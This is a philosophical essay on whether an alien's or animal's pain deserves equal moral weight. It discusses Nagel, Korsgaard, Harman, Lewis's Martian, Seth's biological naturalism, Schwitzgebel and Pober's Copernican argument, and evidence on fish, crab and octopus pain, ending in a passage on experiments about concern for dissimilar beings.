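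People who say that pain is bad "only relative to someone who cares" usually mean someone other than the sufferer. The argument for giving an alien's pain less weight than a human's depends on that reading. If the sufferer's own caring is enough, the alien's pain is as bad as the human's, and a supporter of the impartial view can accept the claim.

Nagel himself gives the sufferer something like this role. He thinks people have the authority to settle the value of their own inner states, but not of things outside them. A professor's wish for a statue of himself on campus after his death doesn't give everyone a reason to put one up, but if he is in pain, nobody is better placed to say that his condition is bad.

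### Korsgaard's criticism

Korsgaard thinks that "a bad thing, period" could mean two things, and that Nagel never quite chose between them. On the first view, which she calls Objective Realism, values exist whether or not any creature can perceive them. Pain is simply bad, and we notice that it is. On the second, Intersubjectivism, values exist for all rational agents but wouldn't exist without them. Your pain is bad for you, and it becomes bad for everyone because of the attitude we take towards one another.

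Nagel mostly sounds like a realist about pain, but he also writes that if cockroaches can't think about what they should do, there is nothing they should do. Korsgaard sees a tension between these two positions. If pain is bad in itself, the pain of animals that can't reflect must be bad in the same way as ours. Reasons and values would then exist even in a world where no creature could respond to them, but Nagel ties reasons to creatures that can respond to them.

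This is a fair criticism of Nagel, who treats "it is bad" and "there is a reason to stop it" as equivalent. But he could give up the equivalence without changing much else in his view. Pain would be bad in a world that contained only suffering animals, just as a fire can be dangerous on an island with no firefighters, and anyone who arrived and could help would have a reason to.

Korsgaard's alternative is less clear about aliens. She says we should help other people out of respect for their humanity, but also mentions friendships, marriages and local communities as possible sources of value. That could lead back to the own-kind view, because humans might owe an alien nothing until they had formed some relation with it. However, Kantians like Korsgaard use "humanity" for the capacity for rational choice, so an alien that could reason would have it. An alien that could feel agony but not reason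 is a harder case for the view as she stated it in 1993. She later extended her ethics to all sentient creatures. In *Natural History of the Good Selections* (Korsgaard 2025), from a book in progress, she argues that everything good must be good *for someone*. If everything bad must likewise be bad for someone, the alien's agony easily meets that condition, since it is bad for the alien.

The two readings also differ on whether suffering adds up across creatures. A realist can say that two pains in different creatures are worse than one. An intersubjectivist will usually deny this, because each pain is bad for the creature that feels it, but the sum isn't bad for anyone. The disagreement matters a great deal when there are many sufferers on one side, though not when a bystander compares one alien with one human.

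Some philosophers doubt that anything can be bad "period". Peter Geach pointed out that a yellow bird is a yellow animal, but a good singer needn't be a good person, so "good" seems to need a noun to complete it. Judith Thomson similarly argued that whatever is good is good in some way. Michael Zimmerman replies that intrinsic goodness is a moral way of being good, since we are morally required to favour what has it. This seems enough for Nagel, who can drop the word "period" and say that everyone has a moral reason to want the pain to stop.

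### Three claims that people call relativist

It is easy to reject the impartial view for the wrong reason, because people use "relative" for at least three different claims.

Reasons can depend on the agent, like a mother's special reason to save her own child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Nagel called such reasons "subjective" in 1970. This was confusing because Moore and many others used that word for claims about people's attitudes.

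Another is that moral status depends on a relation, such as resemblance to the one judging.

The last is that moral truth depends on a standpoint. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman, in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, compares morality with motion. An object moves only relative to some background, such as the Earth or the Sun. In the same way, he thinks, an act is wrong only relative to a moral framework, which is a set of demands that people have strong reasons to follow.

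A person can accept any one of these claims without the other two. Nagel accepts that some reasons depend on the agent, but thinks that pain is bad for everyone to the same extent and that this is simply true. Someone else could believe that pain counts for more the more humanlike the sufferer is, and that this is an objective truth, binding even on Martians. A relativist about moral truth could have a framework that requires equal concern for all suffering, with no exceptions for family.

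In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman distinguishes several versions of relativism. One, which he calls normative moral relativism, is roughly the view that different people can be subject to different *ultimate* moral demands. This goes further than saying that people have agent-relative reasons, since parents who each put their own child first can all be following the same demand.

### Harman's aliens

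In *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish edition of a 1975 paper, Harman (2015) imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and don't care at all about human life or happiness. The fact that an action would hurt us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that hurting us would be wrong *of them*. We would fight back and think of them as terrible enemies, but we wouldn't accuse them of failing to do what they ought to do.

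He explains this with what he calls inner judgments. When you tell someone that they morally ought to do something, you imply that they have a reason to do it, and that you endorse the reason. He writes the judgment as a relation between four things:

Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*)

Here *A* is the agent, *D* the action, *C* the considerations that bear on the case and *M* the agent's motivating attitudes. The formula means roughly that, given *M* and *C*, *D* is what *A* has the best reasons to do. Harman suggests that *M* usually consists of intentions, shared by the speaker and the listeners, to keep to an agreement that is often unspoken. The aliens have no such agreement with us. Neither does Harman's contented employee of a murder business, who was raised to despise outsiders and would just laugh if we told him not to kill a bank manager.

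The argument depends on Harman's stated assumption that reasons come from an agent's goals, desires or intentions. Kantians disagree, because they think reason alone can give someone a motive. Anyone who thinks the pain itself gives the aliens a reason, whether or not they care, would also disagree.

Harman found that his students divided over this. He told them that invulnerable Martians had "no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming human beings", and asked whether it could still be wrong for them to harm us. Some said no. Others said yes, but took it back when he reminded them that the Martians had no reason to refrain. Others said they had taken him to mean no *selfish* reason, and didn't see how the Martians could lack a moral one. Harman regards this last reply as a strong sign that a student isn't a relativist. The example is therefore limited, because only someone who already thinks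 that reasons depend on what an agent cares about will find it easy to imagine the Martians as he describes them.

Even if we accept Harman's account, it gives no support to torturing aliens. If some humans tortured aliens for fun, a relativist whose own framework forbids cruelty could call them evil, and she could say that what they do is wrong and ought not to happen. Harman allows all these judgments. He says that "it was wrong of him" sounds odd when said of Hitler because it is too weak, and that we would rather call Hitler evil. The relativist would have to give up saying that the torturers *ought* to stop only if the suffering did not move them at all. Most real people who are cruel to animals care about some suffering, so she could usually say that they ought to stop.

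The aliens' pain can count even though they have no agreement with us. People can agree among themselves to protect outsiders, as they do when they pass laws against cruelty to animals. In Harman's account, the agreement determines who can have obligations, but it doesn't have to determine whose pain counts.

### Concern as a choice and weight on loan

People on internet forums sometimes put the relativist idea more bluntly. One contributor calls it crazy to think we should care about other minds simply because they exist and experience things much as we do. In a short story on the same forum, aliens torture a trillion simulated copies of a few people to make Earth surrender. A general who doesn't care about simulations goes back to bed. His assistant, who does care, has nightmares. When the assistant's therapist offers to teach him to stop caring, he protests that he doesn't want to.

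The therapist gets the assistant to admit, correctly, that the general is not being inconsistent. But this is a weak defence, since a general who ignored the pain of left-handed people could be consistent too. The assistant has a stronger point when he protests that therapy would end his nightmares but not the torture, which is what he objected to.

A relativist can agree with him. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that if our attitudes give things their value, the attitudes we actually have may do so even in imagined worlds where we have different ones. So someone who thinks human concern makes torture bad can still say that torture would be bad in a world where therapy had stopped everyone from caring.

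On a related view, animals, and perhaps aliens, matter morally only because humans care about them. Suppose a father feeds his daughter's goldfish for her sake, because he loves her and she loves them. On this view, if she loses interest in the fish, he no longer owes them anything, because any moral weight they had came from hers.

This is a fair description of the father, but not of his daughter. She feeds the fish because they are hungry, and "because I care about them" would be a strange reason to give. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe, when we act for a thing's own sake, our reason is the thing's features, and our desire stays in the background. So the idea of a loan doesn't fit the daughter, even though her concern is supposed to make the loan possible.

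A lender also needs something to lend. The daughter has weight of her own, and a defender of the idea has to explain why she has it and the fish don't. If the answer is that she can suffer, the fish may be able to suffer too. If the answer is that she is human, or that her father loves her, we are back with the own-kind view. (This is a problem for loans in particular. Korsgaard used to think that whatever gives things value must itself be valuable, but she gave that up, and a view on which we simply confer value needn't include it.)

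If aliens' agony matters only because humans care about them, it would stop mattering if every human stopped caring, however bad it was for the aliens. Similarly, McMahan's Martian would be kind to a severely impaired human only for the sake of the people who cared about that human. Few of us would be satisfied with that explanation of why the human matters.

### What the realist thinks is missing

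*Moral realism and alien invasions* (2019), a short blog post, defines moral realism as the view that there are moral truths that hold whatever we believe, feel or prefer. If one of these truths is that torturing people is wrong, it would still be wrong if we all approved of it. A relativist can also say that torture would still be wrong in that case, because she can judge the imagined world by the standards she has now.

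The realist will reply that enthusiasts for torture can also judge our world by their standards and condemn us for spoiling their fun. The relativist thinks that each side is right relative to its own framework. Harman accepts this result when a vegetarian says that eating meat is wrong and a meat-eater denies it. Both statements can be true, just as you can be at rest relative to your chair and moving relative to Saturn. But the vegetarian and the meat-eater thought that they were contradicting each other. The realist agrees that they were, and believes that the torturers are mistaken because they have overlooked or misjudged something about the pain.

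*The Moral Copernican Principle*, a forum post, defends relativism by comparing moral standpoints to places in the universe. The Earth has no privileged position, but it is still a better place for humans than Mars because we need to breathe. Similarly, some moral standpoints suit human brains better than others, so a relativist needn't treat them all as equally good for her. But a standpoint that permits torturing aliens might suit humans very well, even though the aliens would suffer.

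The relativist can reasonably answer that the realist's extra truth wouldn't help the victims. Harman's aliens could learn that hurting humans is objectively wrong and keep hurting them, and the realist would have to fight them just like everyone else. *Moral realism and alien invasions* suggests a possible practical difference. Clever aliens have probably discovered the same physics as we have, so if moral truths can also be discovered, they are more likely to share our belief that it is wrong to enslave intelligent creatures. This is plausible, but the aliens would also have to care about being moral, and similar evolutionary pressures might have given them similar beliefs even if realism is false.

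The relativist can't give the realist a sense in which the victim's complaint is correct even if no onlooker's framework recognises it. This is a real loss only if complaints can be correct in that sense, and neither side has a conclusive argument about whether they can.

We can decide how much weight the alien's pain should get without settling this question. Emotivists believe that moral judgments express feelings, so that "pain is bad" means something like "boo to pain!" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even people with views like this need to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic value. An emotivist can disapprove of pain as such, or only of pain in brains like her own. If she chooses the second, she has to defend the restriction, and emotivism doesn't give her a reason for it.

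## Whether a brain unlike ours can suffer

In the example of a bystander who has to choose between a human and an alien, the alien is in pain by assumption. But some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that a creature without neurons could feel anything, and a few have similar doubts about fish.

### Lewis's Martian

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", a 1980 essay, the American philosopher David Lewis imagined a Martian with a hydraulic mind, which has fluid-filled cavities instead of neurons. If you pinch the Martian's skin, small cavities in his feet inflate, and he groans and tries to make you stop, as we would. Lewis thought that such a creature could exist and would be in pain.

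If pain is a kind of neural activity, Lewis was wrong to think his Martian could feel it, because the Martian has no neurons. Functionalists hold instead that pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes distress, groaning and attempts to escape. Neural activity plays this role in humans, and inflated cavities play it in the Martian. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, the idea that different physical states can be the same kind of mental state. It doesn't follow that anything could have a mind. Pober and Schwitzgebel point out in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* that cups can be made of glass or ceramic but not of air.

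Lewis also wanted his theory to cover a madman, a human whose pain has abnormal effects. It makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. Simple functionalism implies that he isn't in pain. Lewis therefore proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that has the typical causes and effects of pain in its population, which is usually its species. The madman is in the state that has those causes and effects in most humans, so he counts as being in pain.

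On this view, someone's pain depends on other people. Suppose that a state does the job of pain in most humans but the job of hunger in the madman and a few others like him. If only those few survived, the state would do the job of hunger in the whole population, and the madman's pain would turn into hunger without any change inside him, which is very hard to believe. One could count dead members of the population too, but then his pain would depend on history that had left no trace in his brain. Only the madman's case creates this problem, so someone who gives up the claim that he is in pain can keep the simpler view, on which the Martian is in pain because of what goes on inside him.

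Critics complain that functionalism leaves out how pain feels, and Lewis discusses them in the *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983). He had already argued in the essay that having pain and feeling pain are "one and the same", so a theory of which states are pain is also a theory of which states hurt. This is right, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that playing the causal role of pain is enough to make a state pain.

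The postscript also considers people who don't know what Vegemite, a yeast spread, tastes like because they have never tried it. Lewis thinks they lack abilities, such as recognising or imagining the taste, rather than information. If he is right, we can't imagine how inflated foot cavities feel because we lack an ability, and this gives us no reason to think that they feel like nothing.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

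The best-known argument that other materials could support a mind starts with a human brain. It goes roughly like this:

1. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
2. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so you behave as before.
3. The surgeon repeats this until you have no neurons left. You still say that your toe hurts.
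4. If your pain had gone, either it vanished with a single chip or it faded while you kept insisting that nothing had changed. Neither seems plausible.
5. So a silicon brain can be in pain.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the British neuroscientist Anil Seth collects several objections to the argument. One, from the American philosopher Ned Block, is that it assumes its conclusion. If feeling depends on neurons, your experience would change as the surgeon replaced them, and you might not notice, because we don't always experience such changes as changes. Pober and Schwitzgebel agree that we could reasonably doubt what you said halfway through the operation.

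Another objection is that nobody could make the chip. Neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of points. Tiny differences in timing can have large effects later. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which a chip wouldn't need to do. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that the brain's functions have evolved to depend on its chemistry in so many ways that silicon probably couldn't reproduce them, so a perfect replacement for a neuron would probably have to be another neuron.

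Seth argues that imagining the chip teaches us little about our world, because the laws of nature probably rule it out. He seems to be right, and the same objection weakens Tomasik's copied brain once silicon chips start to replace its neurons. But the failure of an argument doesn't make its conclusion false. The alien isn't a human with replaced parts. For it to suffer, its cells only have to produce pain, not do everything that ours do.

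### The case for living matter

Seth has his own reasons for thinking the material matters. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting the signals it will receive and correcting its errors. Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body and serve mainly to regulate it. For example, our blood pressure rises briefly when we stand up, which stops us from fainting. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this regulation.

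Seth then argues that this self-maintenance extends down to individual cells. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself, whereas a car factory makes cars and not factories. We can separate a computer's program from the machine that runs it, but Seth sees no such boundary in a brain, since even a single neuron keeps itself alive while it sends signals. So feeling may depend on living material. A simulated rainstorm doesn't get anything wet, and a computer that simulated a brain might likewise feel no pain.

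This theory bears on suffering because it tries to explain why some experiences feel bad. But even if it fully explains human feelings, something else might produce feelings in other creatures. Seth distinguishes the claim that we can understand human consciousness only through our nature as living things from the stronger claim that consciousness depends on life. He considers the first easier to defend. Johannes Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

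Lewis's Martian could also pass Seth's test, however little his insides resemble a brain, if he has to keep his fluids at the right pressure or die. Seth rejects the idea that only carbon-based life can be conscious, and allows that other kinds of life might do the same work of maintaining themselves.

*Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, by Block, distinguishes the role a process plays in the brain from the biological machinery that carries it out. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block thinks many theories of consciousness neglect the possibility that consciousness requires the machinery itself. One could reply that the machinery is only more computation on a smaller scale. Block admits that this is arguable at any given level, but he thinks that at a small enough scale we reach something that isn't computation.

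A crab has neurons that work by electricity and chemistry, as ours do, but it does far less with them. A hypothetical Martian does everything we do but has no neurons. We should be more confident that the Martian suffers if suffering depends on what a system does, and more confident that the crab does if it depends on the physical mechanism.

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel asks what biological material would contribute. He considers the possibility that it gives animals some ability that computers could never match. Defenders of this view then have to name the ability and show both that consciousness requires it and that computers can't have it. If frogs are conscious, these defenders must explain why no computer could ever do what a frog does, which looks like a risky prediction.

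Alternatively, a system might match an animal in every important ability and still feel nothing because of its material. Schwitzgebel can't rule this out, but he thinks this would make consciousness oddly unimportant to the mind. Suppose an alien guards its wounds, begs for painkillers and dreads its next injury, just as we do. Anyone who says it feels no pain because its cells have the wrong chemistry needs to explain why the chemistry matters so much.

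### The Copernican argument

In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober offer a different argument for minds in other materials, one that doesn't require anyone to copy a human brain. They call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whether or not it feels anything. Their argument has three premises.

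The universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, counting past and future ones. We can observe about a trillion galaxies, so this requires only one such species for every billion galaxies. In a recent survey of scientific estimates, the median was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. Some astrobiologists think we might be the only one, and if they are right, the argument's first premise is false.

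These species differ substantially in what they are made of. Pober and Schwitzgebel count a difference as substantial if the basic chemical building blocks are different. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a set of twenty amino acids, but there are about 10^54 possible sets, and one search found thousands of alternatives that also looked good. Conditions on other planets may favour other chemistry. In clouds of sulphuric acid like those on Venus, silicon could fill some of the roles that oxygen and nitrogen have in our bodies, though life with silicon instead of carbon as its backbone is probably impossible, according to research Pober and Schwitzgebel cite. A sophisticated creature presumably also needs a large body and fast signals between its cells, but Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why only our chemistry could provide these.

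The premise that some species with different chemistry are conscious rests on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. Astronomers assume, until they have evidence to the contrary, that we don't occupy a special place in the universe. Likewise, we should assume that we aren't special in being conscious when other species behave in equally sophisticated ways. Suppose that at least 200 out of a thousand such species are conscious. They could all share our chemistry, but that would be a strange coincidence unless our chemistry had some special power to produce consciousness, and nobody has shown that it does.

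It follows that consciousness can exist in substantially different materials.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning proves too much, since it seems to imply that we should be surprised that we have ten fingers and boulders don't. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) answer that the reasoning applies only to properties that are special, as a royal flush is among poker hands, and not merely rare. Consciousness qualifies because many people think it gives life its value. Schwitzgebel and Pober add that the reasoning applies only where we don't already know the answer, and we already know that we differ from boulders.

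A further objection is that only a conscious creature can notice that it is conscious. However rare consciousness is, those who wonder about it will always find that they have it, just as living things always find themselves on habitable planets. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that we can define an observer by its behaviour, so that an unconscious alien astronomer counts as one. This seems to avoid the objection more than answer it. But they also argue that if some sophisticated species are conscious and others aren't, some important difference should explain why. That argument doesn't depend on how surprised we should be that we are conscious, and may be the stronger part of their case.

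Pober and Schwitzgebel accept most of what Block, Cao and Seth say about neurons, and agree that a humanlike mind may well need a humanlike brain. But they report that Block also argues that similarity to humans, described at the right level of detail, is the only sufficient reason we have for thinking another creature is conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel think philosophers were drawn to this view because they concentrated on copies of human beings. Even on Earth, nervous systems vary a good deal. Our neurons usually have separate branches for receiving and sending signals, whereas many mollusc neurons use the same branches for both.

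The argument concerns consciousness, but the alien would need more than consciousness to suffer. It might be like one of Chalmers's Vulcans, which think and plan but never feel pleasure or pain. We can extend the principle to bad feelings, since it would also be a strange coincidence if only humans and our relatives had them. That seems reasonable for creatures that evolved in dangerous places and can be injured, but it is only a starting assumption that evidence could overturn. Schwitzgebel and Pober say they would start to doubt if the aliens turned out to be hollow, or solid wood throughout.

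Their principle also implies that we shouldn't assume our consciousness is greater or better than an alien's. Someone who thinks the alien's pain is probably fainter than ours therefore needs evidence beyond the alien's strangeness.

### Systems built to imitate us

Schwitzgebel and Pober call something a mimic if it has a visible feature because that feature resembles a feature of something else and an audience reacts to the resemblance. Viceroy butterflies, for example, look like poisonous monarchs, which keeps birds away whether or not viceroys are poisonous themselves. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is also a mimic. Its designers chose that sound because people use it to greet one another and they knew children would enjoy it, but the toy isn't greeting anyone.

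They apply this to language models such as ChatGPT, which first learn to produce text by matching human writing. When a person writes "that hurts", the best explanation is usually that something hurts, but when a language model writes it, the best explanation may be that people write such things. So these words would be good evidence of pain in a human, or in an alien who had never heard of us, but they are poor evidence in a system that learned them from us.

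This doesn't prove that the system feels nothing. The easiest way to imitate a feature is sometimes to have it, and Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that later training, which rewards models for correct answers and successful actions, makes them less like pure mimics. The argument only removes one reason to believe that models are conscious. It is compatible with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle of substrate non-discrimination, because it uses a system's origin as evidence about whether it feels anything, not as a reason to care less if it does. Pober would assume that current computer chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, while Schwitzgebel would keep the possibility open.

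Nobody built fish or crabs to impress us, so their behaviour is easier to use as evidence.

### Fish and the missing cortex

Fish could still feel pain even if Brian Key is right that humans need certain structures in the cortex to feel pain and that fish lack them. Humans also need a visual cortex for normal sight, yet fish see without one. Key can reply that fish may respond to both light and injury without experiencing anything. But then he needs a reason to think that only a cortex can produce experience, and he can't get one from evidence about humans alone.

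In 2013, Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel described a man who had lost the insula on both sides of his brain. Many researchers link this part of the cortex to feelings, but he still felt pain and pleasure. His case shows that people can feel pain without an insula, though not that they can do so without any cortex.

Birds are another problem for the argument. They don't have a layered cortex like ours, but a differently organised region of their forebrain performs many of the same functions, and crows and parrots are among the most intelligent animals. If pain required a layered cortex, an injured parrot would feel none. Anyone who replies that birds have an equivalent structure must also consider whether the fish pallium is one.

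Those who doubt that fish feel pain rightly point out that an animal can pull away from something harmful without feeling anything, as people with certain spinal injuries do when something pricks their feet. Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues therefore looked for behaviour that a reflex wouldn't explain. They injected acid or bee venom into the lips of rainbow trout. The trout rocked from side to side, and those given acid rubbed their lips on the gravel. Both groups took about twice as long as other trout to start eating again. In a later experiment, injured zebrafish left the tank compartment they normally preferred and moved to a bare one with painkiller in the water.

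A fish that gives up something it likes to get a painkiller is doing more than pulling away from harm. This behavior isn't conclusive, since an unconscious system could in principle do the same, but it is much better evidence about whether the fish feels pain than the number of layers in its brain.

### Birch's markers

Evidence of this kind is even more important for octopuses and crabs, whose brains evolved separately from ours. In 2021, Jonathan Birch and several colleagues reviewed the research on both groups for the British government. They looked for eight signs:

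1. The animal has receptors that respond to damage.
2. Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the receptors to those parts.
4. Painkillers or anaesthetics change how it responds to injury.
5. It weighs avoiding harm against getting something else it wants.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by guarding or tending a wound.
7. It learns to associate harm with places or signals, in a way that goes beyond simply getting used to something.
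8. It values painkillers when it is injured.

None of these eight criteria requires a cortex. The first three concern anatomy, but they describe what the parts do rather than what they look like. Birch and his colleagues found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses, which clearly met seven of the criteria, and strong evidence in true crabs, which clearly met five.

Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel tested hermit crabs for the fifth sign. Hermit crabs live in the empty shells of sea snails and prefer some kinds of shell to others. The researchers attached wires to the shells and gave the crabs small electric shocks. Crabs in less preferred shells were more likely to leave than crabs in preferred ones. Among the crabs that stayed, those that had received shocks were quicker to move into a new shell when the researchers later offered one. In another experiment, fewer crabs left their shells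 when the water smelled of a predator.

The crab seems to weigh the shock against the value of its shell, whereas a simple reflex would drive it out of any shell. An unpleasant feeling would be one way to make that comparison, but a simple machine could also be built to weigh harms against benefits, and probably nobody would think it suffered. This is why the researchers looked for several signs rather than one. In octopuses, the signs fit together well. Robyn Crook found that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had been placed after an injection of acid, tended the injured spot, and came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic.

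Insects meet some of the criteria too. Bumblebees avoid a hot feeder if a cooler one offers equally sweet sugar water, but use the hot one more if its sugar water is sweeter. Birch calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough to work out what might harm the animal and how to protect it. He puts fish, octopuses, crabs and insects in this category. Governments can use the category to act before scientists agree, but they can't use it to judge how likely it is that an insect suffers, or how badly.

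The New York Declaration similarly says there is a "realistic possibility" of consciousness in fish and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. Laws differ in which invertebrates they cover. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises vertebrates as sentient, along with octopuses, crabs and their relatives, but not insects. It requires a committee to examine whether ministers have properly considered animal welfare, but doesn't itself ban any treatment of crabs. The European Union's rules on animal experiments cover octopuses but not crabs. California banned octopus farming in 2024.

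### A state that feels nothing like our pain

It might be much harder to judge whether an alien is suffering than whether a crab is. Suppose that injury puts the alien into a state, *Q*, and that the alien avoids *Q* and learns to stay away from whatever causes it. But *Q* has none of the sharpness, throbbing or bodily location of human pain, and nothing in the alien's body resembles the processes that make us hurt.

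*Q* doesn't have to feel like human pain. It might be like the sense of doom that some people with sepsis report, which feels terrible but has no location in the body. Pober and Schwitzgebel note that the more finely we describe a property, the fewer materials can produce it. "Pain exactly like a human toothache" may well require human nerves, but "a state that feels bad" is a much broader description, so more materials might produce it.

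Avoidance isn't enough to show suffering, though, since a bacterium swims away from poison and a robot vacuum cleaner turns back at the top of the stairs. To test whether *Q* matters to the alien apart from the damage that causes it, we could offer the alien a drug that removes *Q* but does nothing for the injury. If it gave up food or company for the drug, even when it understood that the wound would heal no faster, it would apparently object to *Q* itself. We could also find out whether *Q* crowds out its other interests and whether the alien dreads it.

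All of this would still leave some doubt, because the alien might want *Q* to stop without feeling anything. On Seth's theory, we should also check whether *Q* helps the alien stay alive. The Copernican argument gives us reason to start by assuming that such a sophisticated creature is conscious. If it is, and it tries desperately to get rid of *Q* for no further reason, then *Q* seems to have almost everything we could mean by "feels bad".

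### When there may be no answer

Some philosophers think we could know everything about *Q* and still not have an answer. David Papineau, a British materialist, argued in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002) that our concepts of experience are vague. We form these concepts from our own case. In us, the job that pain does and the neural activity that does it always occur together, so our use of the concept doesn't settle which of the two it refers to. In the Martian, something other than neurons does that job. If Papineau is right, there may be no fact for better instruments to discover about whether the Martian is in pain.

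Something similar happened when people started to make drinks from almonds. Nobody had needed to decide whether the word "milk" applied only to something that came from an animal, so even a complete chemical analysis couldn't show whether the drink was milk.

It is hard to accept that pain could have borderline cases, because it seems that either something hurts or it doesn't. Seth, for example, assumes that whether a thing is conscious is a matter of fact, not of social or linguistic agreement. Anyone who thinks consciousness is something beyond the physical world will probably agree. But a materialist can't rely on the feeling that there must be an answer, since our own pain is never a borderline case and may mislead us about how sharp the boundary is.

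Geoffrey Lee has also argued that materialists should expect such cases, and he questions whether the boundary of consciousness matters as much as we suppose. Schwitzgebel and Pober discuss the idea that aliens in different galaxies might have "schmonsciousness" or "bronsciousness" instead of consciousness, and that these could give their lives just as much meaning and value. On this view, even if we decided that *Q* isn't strictly suffering, we could still have as much reason to stop it.

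If the facts don't settle whether *Q* is suffering, people have to decide how to treat it, and they may make similarity to us part of that moral choice. Bensinger and Tomasik's dispute about the steam engine was partly about how to make this choice. One person could extend the concept of suffering only to states much like ours, which would exclude the alien's. That person would be denying that there is any definite suffering to weigh, whereas a supporter of the similarity view would give the alien's suffering less weight. So a defender of the impartial view can't simply accuse the first person of counting equal suffering unequally.

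The expected-value formula doesn't help much either, because a probability of one half normally means that we don't know the answer, and here there would be no answer to know. We could still give *Q* half weight as a compromise, but we couldn't use the formula to show that half was right.

We can still ask which similarities should guide the decision. We try to relieve our own pain because it is awful and we want it to end, not because neurons produce it. If *Q* is like our pain in the way it takes over the alien's life and makes the alien desperate to escape, that seems a better reason to include it than a difference in chemistry is to leave it out. A critic could rightly object that this favours the role pain plays over the physical mechanism that produces it, a choice Papineau thinks the concept leaves open. But the choice is now about what to care about, and someone who chooses the mechanism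 has to explain why it deserves concern.

The aliens would face the same choice about us. Their word for suffering would have developed to describe *Q*, and human pain would be a borderline case of it. If they decided that only states much like their own should count, they could burn us without believing they had caused definite suffering. We would want them to consider how badly we wanted the pain to stop.

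## What experiments show about concern for similar and dissimilar beings

Hume thought that resemblance strengthens sympathy, and many people have the intuition that pain matters less in a creature very unlike us. Psychologists have measured how common this intuition is and tried to explain it. Their results can help us judge how far to trust it, but they can't settle how much an alien's pain should count.

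### Photographs of 52 species

*Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, 2019) describes an online experiment from late 2018 in which about 3,500 people each saw 22 pairs of photographs. The photographs covered 52 species: humans, 46 other animals, four plants and a fungus. For every pair, one group picked the creature whose feelings or emotions they thought they could understand better, and the other group picked the one they would spare if both were in danger of death.

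A species' score was the share of its pairings that it won. Scores ranged from 0.91 down to 0.12 for understanding and from 0.79 to 0.08 for sparing. Both were lower the longer ago a species' ancestors had parted from ours, but levelled off at about 611 million years for understanding and 565 million for sparing, though both estimates are rough. The first date is close to when the ancestors of lampreys parted from ours. Miralles and colleagues found no sudden drop at the boundaries people often draw, such as the one between animals and plants.

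People were more willing to spare an oak, and much less willing to spare a tick, than their answers about understanding would predict. Presumably few of them based their choice about the oak on how much it suffers.

The scores aren't weights, although the curve slopes down and then levels off as a weight function might. If everyone thought that a chimpanzee mattered one per cent more than a trout, they would all choose to spare the chimpanzee. A forum post of the same title makes this criticism and adds that other traits, such as the number of neurons, probably vary with evolutionary distance too. The choices also don't show people's reasons. Someone who holds the impartial view but doubts that scallops feel anything would spare the chimpanzee as readily as someone who thinks a scallop's pain counts for less.

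### Aliens in a fire

Imaginary creatures make it easier to change one thing at a time. In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues ran three experiments in which 652 English-speaking adults read about pairs of nearly identical alien species. In one pair, the first species had red blood and DNA with the same four bases as ours, while the second had yellow blood and entirely different bases. Participants had to choose which of two groups, one from each species, to save from a fire. They also rated how conscious each species was from 1 to 100, with "conscious" deliberately left undefined.

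The size of the groups depended on earlier participants' choices. The first person in a chain chose between ten aliens of each species. If that person saved the humanlike group, the next person chose between ten humanlike aliens and eleven of the others. If the first person saved the others, the next person chose between ten humanlike aliens and nine of the others. In a long enough chain, the number of non-humanlike aliens should settle where people are about equally likely to save either group. It should stay near ten if people care only about how many they save.

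Fifty people took part in the first experiment, in five chains of ten. Humanlike biology raised consciousness ratings by about ten points, and the chains ended with an average of 13.6 aliens with unfamiliar biology against ten with humanlike biology. Bodily appearance made no clear difference to either result. Aliens with two hand-like limbs and eyes side by side did about as well as aliens with five limbs and one eye above the other. This fits poorly with Miralles and colleagues' explanation of their own results, that we respond to visible humanlike features.

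Chains of ten are too short to give a reliable exchange rate, so the second experiment used two chains of more than a hundred people each. It also tested each feature separately. The table shows how many aliens without a feature counted as much as ten aliens with it.

| Feature of the ten aliens | Number without it that balanced them |
|---|---|
| Can tell very similar objects apart, such as two shades of red | 16.2 |
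| Can link a flash of light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Wipe off a fleck of dirt they see in a mirror | 12.6 |
| DNA with the same building blocks as ours | 12.2 |
| Eyes side by side | 11.1 |
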